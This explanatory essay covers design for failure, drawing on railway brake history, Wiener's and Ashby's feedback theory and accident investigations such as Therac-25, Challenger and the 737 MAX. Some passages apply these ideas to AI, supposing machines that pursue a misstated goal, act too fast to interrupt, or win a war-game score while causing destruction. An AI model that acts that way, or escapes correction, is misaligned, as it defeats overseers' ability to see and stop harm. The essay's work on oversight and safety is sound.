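# Design for failure: planning for catastrophe in technology and AI systems

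## What does it mean to make catastrophe a design parameter?

Design for failure is the engineering principle that the people who build a system should write down the worst things it could do and make preventing or surviving them a requirement, like cost or performance. A bridge designer following this principle plans from the start for both the traffic the bridge must carry and the flood or snapped cable it must survive, and checks the drawings against both. The principle has a long history in railways, aviation and nuclear power, but its application to artificial intelligence is recent and disputed.

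The usual alternative is to design for normal use and repair faults as they turn up. Most software companies work this way, often sensibly. If a photo app crashes, the user restarts it, the company releases a fix, and nobody is much worse off. But this method works only if failures do little damage and people survive to learn from them. When the first failure could kill people or destroy something irreplaceable, designers have to list the possible failures before the system runs.

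### A brake that fails by stopping the train

The railway air brake is a simple example of a designer choosing how something will fail. In the earliest version, called straight air, a compressor on the locomotive sends air through a pipe to a cylinder on each car, and the pressure pushes the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts or the train comes apart, the cars behind the break lose that pressure and have no air brakes when they need them.

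In the early 1870s, the American engineer George Westinghouse designed an automatic train brake that comes on when air pressure is lost. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air and a valve controlled by the difference in pressure between the tank and the pipe running along the train. Full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the driver lets air out, the valve on each car opens and air from the car's tank pushes the brakes on. A burst hose also lets air out and so stops the train, which meant Westinghouse did not need stronger hoses. Engineers call this design fail-safe, meaning that a foreseen failure leaves the system in a harmless state.

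The other choice had disastrous results near Armagh, in Ireland, on 12 June 1889. The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, published its official inquiry as *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. A train of fifteen vehicles, heavily laden with Sunday-school children and others, stalled just short of the top of a long climb. The railway clerk in charge had the crew divide it so that the engine could take the front five vehicles on ahead. The train had a non-automatic vacuum brake, which released when the crew disconnected the pipe, so only a hand brake in the rear van and some stones under the wheels held the other ten vehicles. The front portion rolled back slightly and bumped them, and they ran a mile and a half downhill into the next passenger train, killing eighty people.

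The inspector, Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, found several human errors. The clerk had ignored the company's rules, the driver had little experience of the line, and staff had locked the carriage doors. But his main remark about prevention was that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. It would have gripped the rear vehicles as soon as the train divided, without anyone on the hill having to act differently.

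Hutchinson had told the same company much the same thing eleven years earlier, after a collision between two portions of another divided train. In July 1889, an MP recalled the company's answer at the time, that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake (Hansard, *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*). According to another question in Hansard that summer, inspectors had been recommending automatic brakes since 1877, in reports on many hundreds of accidents. Some railways refused on principle. The chairman of the London and North Western told a company meeting that no man in his senses would risk trains with a self-acting brake, according to a speech in Hansard. The objection had some merit, since an automatic brake turns every burst hose into an unplanned stop, possibly in a bad place. Within three months of Armagh, Parliament passed an Act that let the Board of Trade compel companies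 to fit automatic brakes to passenger trains. Once the companies had complied, serious accidents from inadequate braking ceased in Britain.

### The basic vocabulary

A *loss* is an outcome that must not happen, such as the passengers' deaths at Armagh or the destruction of a service people depend on. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of finding dangers, leaves the choice of losses to everyone with a stake in the system. Its examples include loss of life, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information.

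A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard was vehicles running loose on a gradient, and the outside condition was another train coming up the same line. Hutchinson worked through what would have happened if the signalling had held that train at the station until the line was clear. The hazard would have been the same, but the runaway vehicles would have lost speed on the level and struck a standing engine or the buffers of a siding, causing a much smaller loss.

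A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or system can stop doing what it should, such as a hose bursting, a valve sticking or a hand brake slipping. People often confuse failure modes with hazards, and Leveson and Thomas warn that "brake failure" is only a possible cause of a hazard. A designer who lists "brake failure" as a hazard will look for broken brakes and may never think of a crew uncoupling a train on a hill.

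An *accident* is an event that causes a loss, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused one but did not. Armagh also included a near miss. The collision split the second train in two, and because that train also had the non-automatic brake, both parts rolled back down the hill. The guard stopped one with his hand brake, and the driver stopped the other a few carriage lengths from it. The Board of Trade inspector called this a "narrow escape" and drew the same lesson about brakes from it as from the deaths.

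### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

*Reliability* means that a part does its job, while *safety* means that the whole system causes no loss. The vacuum brake at Armagh was reliable because it worked as designed, including releasing when the crew disconnected the pipe.

Leveson and Thomas collect accidents of this type, in which no part fails. In one, a car-rental company in Washington State had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

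A system can also be safe without being very reliable. A train with an automatic brake and poor hoses will stop often, but a failed hose will not cause it to run away down a hill. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on software that uses machine learning, borrows another example from Leveson, a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A valve that releases gas early can make even a thin-walled tank safer. The chapter applies the same reasoning to machine learning, where improving a model's accuracy makes mistakes rarer but does not reduce the harm a mistake causes.

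Reliability still matters, especially when a system cannot stop safely. A stopped train is usually harmless, but an aircraft cannot stop at cruising height, so much of its safety has to come from parts that keep working.

### The limits of "fail-safe"

A fail-safe design is safe against particular failures, and it is easy to forget which ones. Peacock (1968) remarked in a British Rail research paper, *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, that nobody had ever precisely defined the "fail-safe" quality of railway brakes. The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 shows why a definition would help.

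According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running so that its compressor would keep the locomotives' air brakes on. Unlike the brakes on the cars, these were straight air brakes. After he left, the running locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters who put it out also shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required. With no compressor running, the air began to leak.

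The pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to make the automatic brakes apply, even though Westinghouse's valve was meant to respond to a loss of pressure. According to a laboratory report by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the pipe pressure was 32 pounds per square inch when the train began to roll, down from a normal 90 or so. Below 40, crews cannot rely on the pipe to trigger an emergency application. The train reached 65 miles per hour, derailed near the centre of the town, and killed 47 people. The automatic brake dealt well with a burst hose or a parted train, but not with a slow leak on an unattended train.

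### Five demands

In practice the principle asks five things of a designer:

1. Name the losses.
2. Search for the paths that lead to them.
3. Remove those paths, or contain what happens along them.
4. Test the result.
5. Keep watching the system in use.

Published procedures include mostly the same tasks but divide them into different steps. *Safety* lists four steps, ending with evidence that the precautions work. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, lists eight, from hazard analysis to certification, including monitoring for as long as the system operates.

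The losses named at the start determine the rest of the analysis. Leveson and Thomas trace each hazard to the losses it could cause, advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, and then invert each one into a rule. For example, "vehicles run loose on a gradient" becomes "vehicles must stay where the crew leaves them". They add a second kind of rule in case the hazard occurs anyway, such as "if vehicles run loose, something must detect them and limit the harm". Both rules deliberately avoid naming a device such as a brake, because doing so this early can lead designers to overlook a better one.

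The search for paths to catastrophe is called hazard analysis. Its methods include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts work out how each part can fail and what would follow, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers commands and feedback. No method guarantees a complete list, as *Safety* acknowledges. Once designers find a path, they can remove it, as automatic brakes do by stopping carriages that separate from a train, or contain the consequences, as better signalling would have done at Armagh.

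A test can pass without checking the safeguard it was meant to check, as happened before the Lac-Mégantic derailment. Railway rules required the engineer to confirm that the hand brakes alone would hold the train. He ran the check with the locomotive air brakes still on, so it could not show whether the hand brakes were enough. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26, but he had set only seven.

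The reason to watch a system in use is that estimates made beforehand can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer estimated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Making catastrophe a design parameter does not guarantee that a loss will never happen. Engineers commonly rank hazards by multiplying how likely an accident is by how bad it would be, and accept some remaining risk. This method is hard to apply to catastrophes because the harm is enormous and the estimated likelihood is often little better than a guess. Treating a catastrophe as a design requirement means the designer must plan for it from the start, even if nobody can agree on the odds.

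### How the principle became a formal requirement

The Act of 1889 required one kind of machine to fail safely in one particular way. The American military later required designers to search systematically for failures of every kind. Accounts usually start with a failure analysis procedure issued in November 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also dates the method to that year, but warns that published histories disagree about both the date and the originator. Other engineers date the first formal methods to the early 1960s, when aerospace programmes began to demand them. The later record is clearer. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced a 1974 standard for ships and applied to all of the department's branches and agencies.

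Missile programmes widened the question from parts to whole systems. Aircraft engineers had long learned by flying an aircraft, fixing whatever went wrong and flying again, but that was too dangerous with nuclear missiles. System safety grew up in response, as the discipline of looking for hazards before the first accident and throughout a system's life. In 1969 the Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882, a general standard that set out what a contractor's system safety programme had to contain.

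Nuclear regulators came closest to making catastrophe a literal design parameter. A *design basis accident* is the worst accident that a plant must be built to withstand. For water-cooled reactors, American rules have long required designers to assume that the largest coolant pipe breaks completely, and to show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel's metal cladding below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers can check a design against these specifications. The weakness is that a plant can meet every requirement and still be unprepared for an accident that its regulators judged too unlikely to include.

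### Why the list is harder to write for AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make them by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model handles its training material well, and then train it further towards the behaviour they want. An AI agent is such a model given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down in advance. The National Academies point out that the training data serve as the specification for a machine-learned component, and that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. They describe a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. No part of the system was broken, and it is hard to imagine an engineer listing this failure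 mode beforehand. The Academies were writing largely about systems that do one job, such as recognising objects on a road. A frontier model takes almost any request, so its failure modes should be even harder to list in advance.

Engineers disagree about how much of the older practice still applies here. *Safety* takes the optimistic view that they can treat the model as an unreliable part and build a system around it that stays safe when the part goes wrong. They can still name the losses, since "an agent destroys a hospital's records" is a loss whatever happened inside the model to cause it. It is less certain that they can find the paths to those losses or contain the damage. Westinghouse's valve had to respond to one physical quantity, the pressure in a pipe, but a safeguard around an agent has to handle actions that nobody thought to list. The less complete the list is at release, the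 more safety depends on watching what the system does afterwards.

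## Why should feedback channels stay open while a system runs?

Somebody has to notice the dangers that designers left off their list, early enough to act on them. That requires a *feedback channel*, which is any route by which information about what a system is doing reaches someone or something able to correct it. Feedback is the central idea of cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It means controlling a machine by what it has actually done instead of what somebody expected it to do. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) gives the example of a lift. The outer door must open only when the lift is there, not merely when someone has sent it to that floor, or a passenger may step into an empty shaft.

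Feedback also saves engineers from having to foresee everything. Wiener, who worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War, also gives the example of a gun whose grease may be warm, frozen or full of sand. It is much easier to measure how far the gun lags behind its orders, and push harder when the lag is larger, than to list everything that might slow the gun down and work out the right push for each case. This corrects for stiffness even from causes that nobody listed. In the same way, a driver can switch from a light car to a heavy truck without learning new habits, because in both he corrects the swerve he sees.

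### Wiener's argument

Wiener warned about machines that escape this kind of correction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, and again in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He started from the claim that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, which may not be the goal they meant. The book compares this to W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. They had not thought to add that their son should live. The article gives a more believable example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

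Many people at the time replied that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, so its makers must remain in charge. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts program written by A. L. Samuel of IBM. The programmer chose the factors it considered, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, but the program adjusted the weight of each factor by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen. A designer can therefore state a goal correctly and still not know how a learning machine will pursue it.

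People often ask for the wrong thing, usually without serious consequences. According to Wiener, this is because they compare intermediate results with what they expected, and so "can turn back before it is too late". For example, a couple building a house may discover when the foundations go in that the kitchen they planned is too small. They don't have to think of everything before work begins, because they can look at the site and change the plan.

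A machine takes away that chance if nobody can inspect it until it finishes, or if it works too fast for people to follow. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but their criticism comes too late if the machine acts before they understand it. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He did not expect people to manage this reliably. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatic car unless it had a handle he could use to take over if the car headed for a tree.

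An off-switch is no use to a person who cannot see what the machine is doing, because they cannot tell when to press it. Wiener illustrated this problem with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but they send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up.

Wiener's evidence consists of folk tales, an imaginary factory and some game-playing programs, so it cannot show how often machines go wrong in this way. His reasoning is more convincing. The worse people are at stating what they want, the more they need to see results along the way. Other safeguards can also work, such as limiting a machine's supplies. A bottle factory with only a week's supply of glass could not bankrupt its owner, even if nobody watched it.

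### The objection to fail-safe devices

By 1964, "failsafe" devices had become fashionable as a protection against accidental nuclear war. Wiener accepted such devices where engineers understood the danger. For example, it is better for a failing pump to empty itself than to explode. But a designer must know about a danger to choose a harmless way to fail, and Wiener pointed out that the worst dangers "do not bear a label on their face". He thought fail-safe devices might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but could not be enough.

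Westinghouse's automatic brake stops the train after any sharp loss of air pressure, even one with a cause he never imagined. A designer can therefore guard against unrecognised causes by identifying the state they have in common.

Feedback could have revealed the slow leak that did not trigger the automatic brakes at Lac-Mégantic. A gauge would have shown the pressure falling for most of an hour. A person reading it could have started another locomotive or set more hand brakes without having predicted a locomotive fire or knowing why the compressor had stopped. But the engineer had left, and the train was unattended.

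Designers have to anticipate dangers that strike too fast for anyone to react. Feedback helps with the dangers they missed, if these develop slowly and affect something that somebody is measuring. Feedback therefore takes some foresight too, since a designer must decide what to measure. But it is far easier to think of monitoring brake pressure than to think of every reason it might fall.

### Four conditions for control

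The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a general theory of regulation around these ideas in 1956. Safety engineers still use four conditions for control that they credit to him. Google's reliability engineers, writing for the computing association USENIX, recommend them as a checklist. The controller must have a *goal*, be able to take *action* that affects the system, have a *model* of how the system behaves, and be able to find out what state the system is in, which is called *observability*.

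The owner of Wiener's bottle factory meets three of these conditions. He wants to make money, he can stop the machines, and he understands that unsold bottles are a loss. He lacks observability, because the bad news takes six months to reach him. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives similar cases, including a driver peering through a rain-covered windscreen and a railway signalman in fog who cannot tell where his trains are. The crew of a ship with a stuck rudder has the opposite problem, because they can see where the ship is going but cannot change course.

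The model is the easiest condition to overlook, because a controller can work for years with a bad one. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that, under its assumptions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. This result is narrower than the title suggests, since many useful regulators are neither as successful nor as simple as they could be. The model can also be tiny. A thermostat's model is little more than the fact that heating raises the temperature.

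An incorrect model of a process can be worse than a crude one. According to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when the controller's model is incorrect. The engineer at Lac-Mégantic wrongly believed that the hand brakes would hold the train because his test of them was flawed.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. He explained it as a game. An opponent picks one of nine disturbances, and the regulator sees it and picks one of three responses. The two choices together determine the outcome, and only one outcome is acceptable. Ashby assumed that no response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Each response can therefore produce the acceptable outcome against at most one disturbance, so the regulator can handle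 at most three of the nine, however well it plays.

Ashby admitted that this is obvious in simple cases. If a press photographer's subjects need twenty different combinations of exposure and distance, the camera needs at least twenty settings. The safety researcher Hollnagel puts the idea in everyday terms, saying that people lose control when something happens that they cannot recognise or cannot respond to.

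The assumption about outcomes matters a great deal, because many defences work by breaking it. Ashby compared a tortoise with a fencer. The fencer wears no armour and must meet each attack with the right parry, while the tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to the same harmless bump. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds this passive protection to the formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

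Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes, all measured as logarithms, and K is the amount that passive protection absorbs. If each response in the game now gives the same outcome against three disturbances instead of one, the minimum V(E) becomes log 9 − log 3 − log 3 = 0, so three responses may be enough to hold the outcome constant.

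An automatic brake can only stop the train, but that is enough for many faults because a stopped train is usually harmless. An AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may have no equally harmless way to stop, so its overseer may need to be able to undo a step, restore a copy or take over the task by hand. Ashby's law, a fact about counting that in his words "owes nothing to experiment", gives only the minimum number of responses needed. An overseer with plenty of responses can still choose the wrong one.

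### Why late feedback is dangerous

Feedback can also make an error worse. Wiener warned that if the correction to his lagging gun is too strong, the gun will swing past its proper position, and the next correction will pull it too far the other way. The swings may grow until nobody can aim the gun. Delay makes this much more likely.

Suppose an operator is trying to keep the water in a tank at a set level. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at hour *t*, in centimetres above the target. Every hour the operator removes a fraction *k* of the error shown on the latest reading, or adds water if the reading is too low. But the reading is *d* hours old, so the error changes like this:

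*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−*d*)

The level is correct until hour 0, when a sudden inflow leaves it 10 cm too high. The operator corrects 80 per cent of the error shown in the reading, so *k* = 0.8. The table shows the error in centimetres for readings of three different ages.

| Hour | Current reading (*d* = 0) | One hour old (*d* = 1) | Two hours old (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
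| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With a current reading, the operator has almost fixed the problem after two hours. With a reading one hour old, the operator does nothing at first, because the old reading shows no error, and then removes 8 cm. At hour 2 the level is only 2 cm too high, but the reading still shows the 10 cm from hour 1, so the operator removes another 8 cm. The level overshoots, then swings by smaller and smaller amounts. When the reading is two hours old, each swing is larger than the last, and by hour 15 the water is 32 cm too low, whereas the error would have stayed at 10 cm if the operator had done nothing.

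Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the exact condition for the error to die away. He credits it to Kuruklis and to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), a paper from population biology. In the notation used here, it is

0 < *k* < 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1))

With no delay, the limit on *k* is 2, because each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. A one-hour delay lowers the limit to 1 and a two-hour delay lowers it to about 0.62, so a correction of 0.8 fails only in the last column. A ten-hour delay lowers the limit to about 0.15.

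An operator with old readings can correct more gently. With readings two hours old and *k* = 0.3, the water never drops more than 2.6 cm below the target and stays within a centimetre of it from hour 11 onwards. But gentle correction works here only because the error does not grow by itself. If it doubled every hour, no value of *k* would let an operator control it with the same rule, even with readings just one hour old. The operator can partly make up for old readings with a model, such as a record of the corrections already made, which helps avoid removing the same 8 cm twice.

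The arithmetic supports keeping feedback channels fast as well as open. It also supports avoiding strong reactions to stale reports, because those reactions can do more damage than the original fault.

### Where feedback fails

Ashby distinguished between reacting to a threat and reacting to the disaster itself. A mouse that runs for its hole when it sees a cat is reacting to a threat. A thermostat on a heated water bath reacts to the disaster, since it cannot respond to someone approaching with a cold flask and acts only after the flask is in and the temperature has begun to fall. Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because its only information comes from the errors it is supposed to prevent, and it would have nothing to act on if it held the temperature exactly constant.

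Small errors usually give warning of large ones. An animal gets thirsty long before it dies of thirst. But Ashby noted that this works only when there are intermediate states between normal and lethal. If the first error is irreversible, feedback about it arrives too late to correct anything, which is also the main objection to learning about catastrophes by trial and error. Wiener saw this problem with a machine that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if their rules left out something people cared about, it might earn a winning score while destroying the country. Feedback from the world cannot fix those rules in time, so the people who write them have to get them right in advance.

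Some irreversible losses have earlier signs that people can watch for. Brake pressure falls before a train moves, and a near miss may reveal a hazard before anyone dies. These signs give people feedback before the disaster, but only if someone has worked out which signs precede it.

Speed is harder to deal with. If a machine acts in milliseconds, its designers may have to use another machine to correct it in time. But the second machine needs a goal too, so Wiener's warning about badly stated goals still applies. People still need some way to check the second machine, even if they can do so only after it has made many decisions.

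Feedback must also be accurate and reach someone who can respond. Before a Google outage in 2021, according to a USENIX article, wrong usage data led an automatic tool to schedule a harmful cut in a service's computing quota, and nobody received a warning during the weeks before the cut took effect.

Organisations can buy sensors and alarms without deciding who will read them or what that person is allowed to do in response. Mary Catherine Bateson, who had met Wiener as a child, made a similar but broader complaint in a 2014 lecture, published as Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener* (2017). She said people had "kept the gadgetry" of cybernetics and drifted away from its account of how whole systems function. Her main concern was the climate, where she saw engineering proposals piling up while governments and university departments failed to act together. She asked whether people had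 learned that stability comes from self-correction rather than standing still.

Bateson offered this as a reflection, without surveying engineering practice. The Google engineers are partly evidence against her, since they now look for hazards with methods that descend from Wiener and Ashby. But their findings support her. The quota tool's designers had worked hard on calculating the right adjustment but understood much less about where its usage figures came from. The engineers report the same imbalance in many of Google's systems, where people often understand the path that carries commands better than the path that brings information back.

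## What do accident investigations show about failures that were left out of the design?

Before each of the four accidents described here, someone had recognised the danger or an important part of it. Investigators reconstructed what the designers knew, which safeguards they gave up, and how far the warnings were passed on.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Three died from the effects, one of whom already had terminal cancer. No official accident inquiry followed, so the standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how AECL had developed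 the software.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current, because a filter absorbed much of the beam's energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, either the X-ray target and filter or a set of magnets to spread out an electron beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a powerful beam could reach the patient without the equipment that made it safe, which was a well-known danger of such machines.

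On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss corrections entered during that time. One part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable into position for electrons. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors measuring it. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later.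 Three weeks after his treatment, the same operator made the same correction and another man received a fatal overdose.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded programming errors. It put the odds that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from. The analysts had considered the right kind of hazard but not the programming errors that led to it.

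An older AECL model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are devices that block an action until conditions are safe. The company decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago worked out why his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever new students practised on it. Their unusual typing triggered the same software error, but the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

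In *Medical Devices*, her later account of the accidents, Leveson points out that the Therac-25's software was highly reliable. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, which encouraged AECL to assume it was safe.

Hospitals had been warning AECL since the first overdose, in June 1985. A physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January.

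AECL did not install it then. The company modified the switches that reported the turntable's position and told hospitals that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, even though it was unsure what had caused the accident. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later explained that staff had believed this partly because of AECL's safety claim. The first Tyler overdose came less than a month after AECL's reply.

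In January 1987, a second patient at Yakima received a fatal overdose because of a different software error from the one found at Tyler. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter read zero. The counter returned to zero after reaching 255, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. American regulators then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing one bug at a time could not make the machine safe, since there would always be another. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

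### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its two booster rockets. When a booster ignited, the pressure pushed its joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring outwards to fill the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the morning was near freezing. Hot gas escaped through one joint, and a flame burned into the shuttle's main fuel tank.

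Each joint had two rings so that the second could hold if the first failed. But tests had shown that the joint could open too far for the second ring to seal. In 1982 NASA formally stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup, but it kept flying the shuttle with the same joint.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

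By then, NASA had tolerated damage to the rings for years. The design did not allow for any erosion, but hot gas had eroded a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and decided it was acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, NASA treated their safe return as a reason to accept it again.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, refuted this argument in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. One earlier flight had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design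 has failed and it has no safety factor. Nobody understood why erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as severe on the next one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People come to accept as normal something their own standards once treated as a sign of trouble. NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures, and Vaughan did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Thiokol's engineers had agreed to fly with eroded rings many times before they objected to the cold. An auditor looking for broken rules could therefore have missed the problem.

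Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. NASA seemed to have started with the civil aviation practice of requiring sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failure, and to have counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. It later let blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, although one set had cracked by that point. Some people defended this limit by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

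Feynman also found that estimates of the odds of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring this rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

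NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but for practical purposes they rule out the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight. If that estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but each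 activation of MCAS relied on only one. In both accidents, that sensor read much too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to review its approval of the 737 MAX's flight controls. The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the tail further. The original version acted only if it also received a high acceleration reading. Boeing dropped this condition for low speeds, so one faulty sensor could trigger the stronger version alone.

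The rules for approving a modified aircraft made this kind of growth easier to miss. The MAX was a modification of the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that officials had followed the process for assessing modifications, and that the process worked for separate changes. But the process did not adequately cover the combined effects of many changes, or how pilots would deal with them.

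Sensor failure is relatively easy to foresee, and some people at Boeing had foreseen it. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In 2012, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, and it left MCAS out of the manual it gave them.

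For both Boeing and AECL, a good record in one system was weak evidence of safety in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, reports that Boeing cited the safe record of a similar system on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used more than one sensor. AECL had reused software from its older machines, but not all of the circuits that had protected patients from the software's errors.

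The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had a near miss with the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail and landed safely. Their written report mentioned some of the warning lights but not that they had needed to switch off the motor. Maintenance staff cleared the aircraft to fly, and the next crew did not know what the previous crew had done to land safely.

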